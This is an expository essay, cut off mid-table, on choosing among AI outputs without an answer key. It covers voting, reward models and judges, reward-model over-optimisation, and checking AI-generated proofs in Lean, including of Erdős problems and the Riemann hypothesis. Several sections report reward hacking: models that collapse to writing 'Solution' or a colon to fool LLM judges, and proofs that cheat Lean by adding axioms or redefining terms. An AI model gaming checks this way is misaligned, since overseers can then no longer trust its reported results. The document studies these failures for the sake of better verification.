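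### The "conservation of information" dispute

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), William Dembski and Robert Marks build a general principle on this sort of accounting. Marks is an engineer, and Dembski is a mathematician and philosopher who defends intelligent design, the view that living things are too complex to have arisen without an intelligent agent.

Dembski and Marks start with a combination lock that has five wheels numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different tries have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, which corresponds to 13.6 bits of difficulty. Someone who knows that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to consider, and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. Dembski and Marks call the 5-bit difference active information. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and an assisted one with probability q, the active information is log₂(q/p).

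Their principle is that no search beats random search on average unless it uses information about the problem. They conclude that evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidates by random changes and selection, should not be described as creating new information. In one of their examples, a program searches for the 28-character phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 27 symbols to choose from, guessing whole phrases takes about 10⁴⁰ tries on average. If the program gets feedback after each try on which characters are right, it needs at most 26 tries, because the feedback supplies information about the phrase.

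The mathematics behind the principle is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The statistician Olle Häggström explains it in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), a critique of an earlier book by Dembski. Suppose that each of finitely many candidates has a score from a finite set of values, and a search looks at one candidate after another without repeats. If we average over all possible ways of assigning scores, every search method has the same chance of finding a good candidate within a given number of looks.

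The proof is short. Averaging over all assignments is the same as giving each candidate an independent random score. The search therefore can't use the scores it has seen to predict the rest, so it makes no difference which candidate it checks next. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled pack spread face down on a table. Turning over ten cards finds it with probability 10/52, whatever order you pick them in.

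He objects that real problems don't look like this. If fitness were assigned to DNA sequences at random, changing one letter of a human genome would be as bad as writing a new genome from scratch, and at the actual human mutation rate we would all be dead. But similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which allows a search by small steps to make progress.

Dembski answered that if fitness isn't distributed at random, an intelligent designer must have arranged it. Häggström replies that there is no reason to expect nature to produce a uniform distribution. Similar causes often have similar effects, and ordinary physics and chemistry explain many cases of this without a designer.

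In the 2009 paper, Dembski and Marks accept that some methods do better than average on particular kinds of problem. They justify the uniform starting point with an old principle that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no prior knowledge. They had used this principle against Häggström before. *Häggström* (2007), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog critical of intelligent design, reports his response that a uniform distribution is itself a model assumption. It may be a reasonable way to describe our ignorance, but it isn't evidence about how nature works.

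Even under a uniform distribution, blind search can be good enough when the best candidate isn't needed. The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) quotes the computer scientist Thomas English, who calculated that 916 random tries have a 99.99% chance of finding a candidate in the top 1%, however long the list. This doesn't help with guessing a password, because only one candidate is correct.

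In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) extend the argument to finding a good search method. They prove that the difficulty of finding one grows exponentially with the active information required. A simple version follows from averages. If search methods succeed with probability p on average, at most one in 2ᵇ of them can succeed with probability 2ᵇp or more. Finding a method with 40 bits of active information at random would therefore take about a trillion picks. This again assumes random picking, whereas people who train a language model adjust it in response to examples.

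Dembski still presents conservation of information as a law, most recently in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. The accounting is sound, and it is useful to ask how much information a programmer has built into a search, as with the instructions Schmidhuber chose for his Towers of Hanoi experiment. But log₂(q/p) measures only how much better a search does than a chosen baseline, not where the advantage came from. It could come from a programmer, from training data, or from the problem itself, as when a safe-cracker listens to the lock. In evolution, the survival of some organisms and the death of others supplies information about which variants work, without anyone having to know the answer beforehand.

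## Choosing among a model's answers without an answer key

If you ask a language model the same maths question a hundred times, it will often give several different answers. A benchmark has an answer key that shows which ones are right, but ordinary use doesn't, so you need another way to choose an answer.

### Voting, scoring and judging

The simplest method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which submits the most common final answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and many other wrong answers rarely. With enough votes, accuracy rises from 30% to nearly 100%. If the two percentages are swapped, voting lowers accuracy from 20% to almost zero. Voting therefore works only on questions where the model's most common answer is right. It also needs answers that match exactly, so it suits numerical answers better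 than proofs, since two correct proofs rarely match.

Best-of-N draws N answers, scores each one with a filter and submits the highest-scoring one. The filter is usually a reward model, a language model trained to output a score instead of text. Best-of-N can select an answer that appears only once in the sample, whether that answer is right or wrong.

A third option is a judge model that writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper together. The proposed solution counts the pair as $8 instead of $16 and concludes that he saves $42. A reward model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. A judge that worked through the steps found the mistake and gave it 0.0015, averaged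 over 32 written checks.

To train such judges, Zhang and colleagues had the model Gemini 1.0 Pro check solutions against a correct one, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. The trained judge then worked without a correct solution. When it picked from 16 answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro to each grade-school word problem, accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4%. On harder competition problems, which it had not been trained on, picking from 32 answers to each raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%.

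The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that a written check can't add information about whether an answer is right, because the question and the answer already determine that. But working out whether the answer is right takes computation, and some of that computation happens in writing the check.

### How far best-of-N can move the output

Best-of-N makes any particular answer at most N times as likely, because the answer has to turn up in one of the N draws. If a model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, the best of 1,000 attempts is correct at most once in a thousand times, however good the filter is.

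The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times as likely the selection makes it, then average over the answers that the selection submits. For best-of-N, this is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N nats.

To derive the formula, assume that no two answers have the same score and that no answer is likely enough to turn up twice.

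1. Let u be the share of the model's output that scores lower than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. All N draws fall below u with probability uᴺ, so the highest of them has density N uᴺ⁻¹. This is also how many times as likely best-of-N makes an answer at that level.
3. The logarithm of this factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln u.
4. For the highest of N draws, ln u is −1/N on average, which gives the formula.

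For N = 1,000 the result is 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits. Each further doubling of N adds about one bit.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit, though many papers have treated it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, choosing between them can supply at most one bit, but the formula grows without limit as N increases.

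### Coverage from a list of common answers

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled answer is right, so it doesn't measure how well the right answer can be chosen from the sample. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) showed in *Keep Guessing?* that guessing can account for much of coverage. They tried the same list of guesses on each of 128 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The guesses were the most frequent answers to the dataset's training problems.

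| Source of 1,000 answers per problem | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 most frequent training-set answers | 73% |
| 10 answers from Llama 3 70B, then 990 from the list | 91% |
| 1,000 answers from Llama 3 70B | 97% |

Every model in the Pythia family did worse than the list. Brown and colleagues had reported that the Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of these problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, which looks much less impressive next to a list that reaches 73% without reading the question. On a set of factual questions, the list overtook model sampling once there were enough guesses. (The comparison favours the list somewhat, because its answers are all different and a model repeats itself.)

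Without an answer key, the list is useless. A random pick from it would be right less than once in a thousand tries.

Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model reached the right answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine. Training a model on its own successful attempts would therefore reward faulty reasoning too. Stronger models do better. Brown and colleagues had checked 105 correct answers by Llama 3 8B to easier problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%.

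### When a model's own checks help

A model can also filter its own answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers per question from a model, had the same model judge each one, and compared the accuracy of the answers it kept with the accuracy of all the answers. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models.

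| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy before checking | Trivia: gain | Sudoku: accuracy before checking | Sudoku: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Checking answers hardly helped with trivia. Davidson and colleagues found that models recognise some facts they can't recall, but recognising the right answer helps here only if it is in the sample.

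Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve, and these were small ones on a 4-by-4 grid. Even so, only the largest models gained anything. A gap in computing time therefore doesn't guarantee a gap in accuracy, because the model has to be able to carry out the check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw plenty of maths checking in training but little Sudoku checking, though they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. (A short program could have checked the grids without error.)

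On maths problems, larger models captured more of the possible improvement when the checking method was suitable. Stronger checkers helped more, while stronger generators made mistakes that were harder to catch. Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers the models had approved, but repeating this stopped helping after two or three rounds. By then the models were right more often on the first try, but their coverage over many tries had fallen, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers.

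Different kinds of check partly made up for each other's errors. For the 72-billion-parameter model, each of three ways of checking maths answers gained 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.7.

### Weaver: combining 33 weak filters

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many more filters in Weaver, a system of 33 reward models and judges with up to 72 billion parameters each. The filters differ greatly in quality, so a plain average gives the bad ones too much influence. Learning good weights would normally take thousands of answers labelled right or wrong. Weaver uses labels for only 1% of the questions and otherwise estimates each filter's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others.

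For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right (p = 0.5), and filters A, B and C each accept 60% of all answers. If their verdicts were independent, any two filters would both accept 36% of answers. Instead, A and B both accept 42%, A and C 39%, and B and C 38%. The excess agreement is therefore 0.06 for AB, 0.03 for AC and 0.02 for BC.

Suppose the filters err independently. Each excess then equals p(1 − p) times the product of the two filters' values of t − f, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For filter A, this gives

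(t − f)² = (0.06 × 0.03) / (0.02 × 0.25) = 0.36.

So t − f is 0.6, assuming A is better than chance. Since A accepts 60% of answers overall, it must accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The same calculation gives 80% and 40% for B, and 70% and 50% for C. Only p requires labels.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four sets of questions, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

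| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% |
| The top-ranked reward model alone | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 91.9% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.7% with a single answer.

The method assumes that filters make independent errors, but real filters tend to make the same mistakes on hard questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional filter helped less. They also tried fitting separate weights to groups of questions, sorted by the share of the model's answers that were right, which can't be done without an answer key.

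Running all the filters took about 35 times as much computing as writing the answers. To reduce that computing, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. The small model kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added less than 1% to the computing needed to write the answers. But they trained and tested it on questions from the same dataset, so it may do worse on new kinds of questions.

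### More answers or more checks?

Comparisons between voting and judging often leave out the cost of the judge. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted it. If each of S solutions gets V written checks, the total cost is proportional to

S (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their trained judge had λ = 2, so one solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any.

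In a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 128 MATH problems, the judge needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy. But when the checks are counted, it needed eight times as much computing to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so any computing beyond that had to go to checks to raise accuracy. Checks helped more on hard problems, and on a more difficult competition the judge nearly doubled voting's accuracy, with 256 times the computing.

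With a judge, the best number of solutions grew as the 0.57 power of the computing budget, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the 0.39 power. At a hundred times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about six times as often.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues report that small reward models combined with voting can match or beat reasoning judges that use the same amount of computing.

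### A filter's error curve

If a filter gives scores, we can make it stricter by raising the threshold, which lowers both t and f. The curve of t against f over all thresholds is the filter's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that for a single question, this curve and the density p completely determine the accuracy of best-of-N.

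With two answers, what matters is A, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. The gain over a single answer is

p (1 − p) (2A − 1).

If p is 0.2 and A is 0.8, accuracy rises from 20% to 29.6%.

With a very large number of answers, only the highest scores matter. Let s be the value that t/f approaches as the threshold becomes as strict as possible. Accuracy then approaches

p s / (p s + 1 − p).

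If p is 0.2, the limit is 50% when s is 4 and 90% when s is 36. Two filters can have the same A and very different values of s, so results with a few answers don't show what will happen with many. In one experiment by Dorner and colleagues, several filters performed almost identically with up to three answers and then diverged. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for any N, the results with up to N answers are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%.

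A filter can look better than it is when it is tested on only a few answers. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, false positives lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of answers and f is the fraction of wrong answers the filter accepts. If a filter accepts 1% of wrong answers, the loss is at most 5 percentage points with five answers, but with 500 answers the bound exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

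### Why harder selection finds the filter's mistakes

Choosing from more answers can also make the result worse. Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens only if answers with some higher scores are less likely to be correct than answers with some lower scores.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, and the filter scores each of them 9. One answer in a thousand is wrong but scores 10, and the other wrong answers score below 9.

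| Answers drawn | Chance that the top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

A test on 100 random answers would probably miss the flaw, because usually none of them would score 10. The search draws many more answers and keeps whichever scores highest, so it will eventually find an answer that scores 10.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, known as over-optimisation. Human ratings cost too much for the experiment, so a large reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those for best-of-N, and then checked how the large model rated the winners. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

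d (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better true scores.

Random noise in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall in true quality. If the score were true quality plus normally distributed noise, harder selection would still raise true quality on average, though by less than it raises the score. One possible explanation is a type of bad answer that the reward model consistently overrates.

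A later study relates the possible gain to the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. If a share q of all answers is relevant to a given question, and true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain from selection is at most

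σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)}),

where K is the KL divergence in nats. The comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the proof assumes that they provide no information about any others.

With 300,000 comparisons and q = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, which best-of-N reaches at about 1,600 answers. Drawing more answers can't raise the limit of 3.6σ, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 3.8σ. The assumption is too strict, because real reward models can generalise to answers they haven't seen, but a formula of this form fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments closely. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also finds datasets on which drawing more answers lowers accuracy.

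Training a model against a filter has similar effects. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 training steps with an exact checker raised the average true score from 0.731 to 0.871. With a flawed checker, the true score fell to 0.667, while the score given by the checker reached 0.940. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that quite different levels of correctness can produce the same training record, so a decline can't be detected from the record alone. Someone has to audit some of the answers by other means, and the audits help only if they cover the kinds of error that the filter misses.

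### Near-empty answers

Some of the judging errors that selection can find are very simple. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one they noticed when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. The judge had the reference answer and only had to compare the model's response with it.

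They then tested a range of judges with ten such responses, including a blank space, a full stop and a colon. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Accepts a blank space | Average of the ten responses | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.7% | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8% | 9.0% | 15.7% |
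| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Larger judges were not always harder to fool, and neither having judges write out their reasoning nor voting among several verdicts reliably helped. Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training judges on 20,000 extra examples of wrong answers, each containing only the first sentence of a solution. These judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, which were not in the training data, and still agreed well with human graders on ordinary answers.

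Such responses seldom come up in best-of-N, because models rarely write a lone colon. But a program that lists all texts, shortest first, produces them immediately. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, the space, full stop, comma and colon are all among the first hundred texts after the empty one. Llama 3 70B accepts a comma on about 80% of the questions, so if it were the judge, the search would stop within those hundred texts about 80% of the time.

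As in Levin's search, even a much better judge would probably accept a wrong text before reaching a right one. A right answer of 1,000 characters comes after about 10¹⁹⁹⁸ shorter texts, so the judge's false-positive rate on those texts would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁸. Setting a minimum length doesn't solve this, because the first text of 1,000 characters in alphabetical order is one symbol repeated 1,000 times.

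### Judging research proposals

Choosing between research ideas is harder still, because nobody can look up which one is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

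With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The original 60% is therefore weak evidence of any ability, especially as it was the best result among several models, and the score below chance may also be bad luck. The labels also record only what experts thought of the proposals, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed.

A judge that is right 60% of the time raises the odds on its choice from 1:1 to 3:2, which is 0.6 bits per comparison. A judge that is right 77% of the time supplies 1.7 bits. If the best of eight proposals in a knockout tournament wins each comparison with probability equal to the judge's accuracy, it wins the tournament 22% of the time with the 60% judge and 46% with the 77% judge, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. With 1,024 proposals, the tournament takes ten rounds, and the best one wins 0.6% of the time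 with the 60% judge and 7% with the 77% judge.

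## Open mathematical problems: proofs read by people and proofs checked by computer

A mathematician can check a proof line by line without an answer key, even if the problem has been open for decades. Proofs in ordinary prose need a human reader or a learned filter, while proofs in a formal language such as Lean can be checked exactly by a program. AI systems now produce large numbers of both kinds.

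### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia writes its proofs in prose and uses a learned filter to judge them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain that they relied on this filter because they didn't have enough experts to read 700 answers.

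| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI filter | 212 |
| Of these, too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The filter cut the reading by 70%, but two-thirds of the gradable answers it passed were wrong. If we count one answer per problem and leave out the ambiguous ones, the filter accepted 137 of at most 625 wrong answers. That is a false-positive rate of at least 22%, so an acceptance supplied at most 2.2 bits of evidence that an answer was correct. We don't know how many correct answers the filter rejected.

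A first group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly cut the list to 27, accepting that this might make their judgements less reliable. Specialists then went through the 27 carefully. They spent longer finding out whether each proof answered the intended question and whether someone had already published it than checking that the proof was correct.

Fifty of the 63 correct proofs did not answer the question Erdős intended. In most of these cases, Aletheia had taken a technical term in a different but legitimate sense, because nobody had given it the website's definitions. In others, the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Aletheia solved problem 75, which was non-trivial, exactly as Erdős had published it, but outside experts pointed out that the published version was a mistake.

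Eight of the 13 remaining answers were to problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these solutions in print and apparently worked out the other three independently. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently did not know they were solving an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source.

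Nine solutions once appeared to be new, but the number fell to five as people searched further. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts only four. The specialists thought none of the five was worth a research paper by itself, though one led to a paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it. People had to deal with about 42 answers for each new result.

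### Referees and the supply of proofs

The First Proof project largely avoids the need for a literature search by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten such problems. According to Liu, experts judged that about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions were correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

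For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also judged novelty, clarity and citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. The grading took between 78 and 117 referee reports, and the organisers will need new ones for every system they test.

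AI companies can produce proofs much faster than that. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts, at two or three reports each, would take 1,444 to 2,166 reports.

AI models can help with the reading. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after Vakil posted it, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Like the security holes that Christiano discussed,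 such errors are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out.

When a model finds no error in a paper, that means much less than when it finds one. Liu describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. A checking program by Liu and collaborators then found one, using an older model.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, both the theorem and its proof are code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. Most of those come from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. (The proof of S(5) relies on a similar system, Coq.)

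Eight days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI. Torres summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three. They have to guard against cheating, because an AI system that tries everything may find a trick that works, such as assuming the result as an axiom or redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator, which compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

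Answering the first question takes someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and gives examples of mistakes in them. One contributor wanted to define polynomials with only odd coefficients, such as 3x² + x + 5, and wrote that the coefficient of xⁱ must be odd for every i. But in Mathlib a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are 0, which is even. No polynomial fitted the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true automatically.

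Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their sources. Of those 14, seven were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended.

Even if few statements are easier than intended, they can make up a large share of the ones that AI systems prove. Suppose that 30 statements in a thousand are much easier than intended, and that a system proves 80% of these but only 2% of the other 970. It will produce 24 valid proofs of misstated problems and about 19 of correctly stated ones, so more than half of its proofs are of misstated problems. The same thing happened with Aletheia's prose answers, where 50 of the 63 correct ones addressed a different question from the one intended.

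The effect is useful for finding mistakes. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, ran a language model on 236 statements from the collection that were marked as open. It settled eight of the problems, two of them after corrections to their statements, and exposed several misstatements by finding short disproofs. One disproof was of the Lean version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture says, roughly, that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be deformed into a sphere in a loose sense is also the same as a sphere in a much stricter sense. Mathematicians assume that any two different points in such a space have surrounding regions that don't overlap, but the Lean version left this condition out. Some spaces without this property are counterexamples to the Lean version but have no bearing on the real conjecture.

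Jiang, Liang and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, argue more generally in their survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) that a formal proof can pass every check and still miss the intended problem or contribute nothing new.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

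The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified that it was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's questions:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
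- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version passed all his checks by the next day. The most thorough check took five hours and used six kernels.

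An exact checker took a day to check a proof that might have taken referees decades. Experts had already done the work on the statement, which they added to Mathlib before anyone had a proof.

### Why a good checker doesn't make listing work

Lean is a nearly perfect filter. It accepts almost no false proofs, and it checks proofs in hours instead of years. In principle, we could list all texts in order and let Lean pick out the proofs. We would need no further information, because "the first valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis" on that list completely specifies a proof, if one exists.

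To estimate how long the list would be, assume that the shorter proof has 50 characters per line and that each character is one of 100 symbols. The proof then has 3.8 million characters, about as many as three of Borges's books, and the number of texts of that length is

100^3,800,000 = 10^7,600,000.

Even at a billion billion texts a second, it would take 10^7,599,982 seconds to go through them all. If the lines had only 30 characters on average, there would still be 10^4,560,000 texts.

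Listing texts from shortest to longest would produce the shortest valid proof first, and that proof could be much shorter than any we know. But even if it had only 1,000 lines of 50 characters, we would have to go through about 10^100,000 texts.

As with the language-model judges, the search would also find false proofs that exploit any flaw in the checker. *Formal Conjectures* mentions an exploitable bug in Lean's kernel, which the developers have since fixed. If a bug allowed a false proof of 10,000 characters, the search would reach it long before a real proof of 3.8 million. This is one reason to want checkers that have been proved correct.

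Language models avoid brute-force enumeration by writing text that is much more likely to be a proof than random characters are, and by using Lean to check parts of it. In Moalla and colleagues' system, the model edits a file, and after every edit Lean returns the errors and what remains to be proved. The model can write "sorry" in place of a missing step and fill it in later.

Testing the parts separately, as Ashby advised, would not be enough. If a proof of 50,000 characters splits into 1,000 gaps of 50 characters each, listing every way to fill each gap still takes up to 1,000 × 100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰³ checks, so the model also has to generate likely steps. Moalla and colleagues' system found its longest proof, which has 7,124 lines, in a single attempt. At 50 characters a line, there are about 10^712,000 texts of that length.

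Lean can confirm that a theorem would follow if all the gaps were filled, but not that they can be filled. If one of the missing steps is false, the model may spend days trying to prove it. As with the logic puzzles, a filter that could always recognise a promising beginning would practically solve the problem.

### Counterexamples and other answers that are easy to check

Some open problems can be settled by finding an object instead of a general proof, and checking the object can be very simple. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to take a point with several coordinates to another point. We can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant from the partial derivatives of the polynomials. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can reverse the first, so no two points can go to the same place.

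In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he found with the model Claude Fable 5. According to Liu, it uses polynomials of degree 7. To check it, we multiply out the determinant, see that everything but a constant cancels, and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same point. People verified the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof-checking system, within a day.

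Tao wrote that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A rough count supports the second claim. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has up to 120 terms, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶⁰ maps, or about 10¹⁷². Someone who knew which terms to leave out could make the list far shorter, but they would then already have most of what they needed to find the counterexample.

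Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, built HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems with answers that are easy to check. All but ten of the problems were unsolved when the researchers chose them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13. It got seven of the ten problems that people had already solved, and produced six new results.

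One open problem is whether three 10-by-10 grids of digits exist that meet two conditions. Each digit must appear once in every row and column, and when any two grids are laid on top of each other, all 100 pairs of digits must occur. Checking a proposal means looking at 300 pairs, but there are 10³⁰⁰ ways to fill in the grids. A failed search would prove that no solution exists only if it covered every possibility.

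In other problems, the task is to find an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. The model gets up to five significant figures, and the checker usually compares 20 digits. If someone tried a trillion unrelated formulas, roughly ten million would match the first five digits by chance, but the chance that any would match all 20 is about one in a hundred million. GPT-5.4 Pro found a formula for one such number, 1.77425…, that agrees to 140 digits. This doesn't prove the formula is correct, but a wrong formula would be extremely unlikely to match so many digits.

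A program can also match all 20 digits by calculating the decimal numerically, without an exact formula. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that had the right digits but broke the rules. Wang and colleagues use a language model to catch such answers, so even this benchmark depends partly on a learned filter.

Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems can't be put in this form, because they require a proof of a general statement.

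### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

Their own benchmark therefore requires proofs in Lean. Bloom picked its 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems, choosing ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if it came from a person. A model can prove or disprove a conjecture. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, and the other four models settled none. Its other 66 attempts produced no proof that passed the checks. No flawed proofs reached human readers, compared with 137 for Aletheia. People did most of their work beforehand, writing and reviewing the Lean statements.

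Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. The table includes these.

| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that settled it | Cost of each success |
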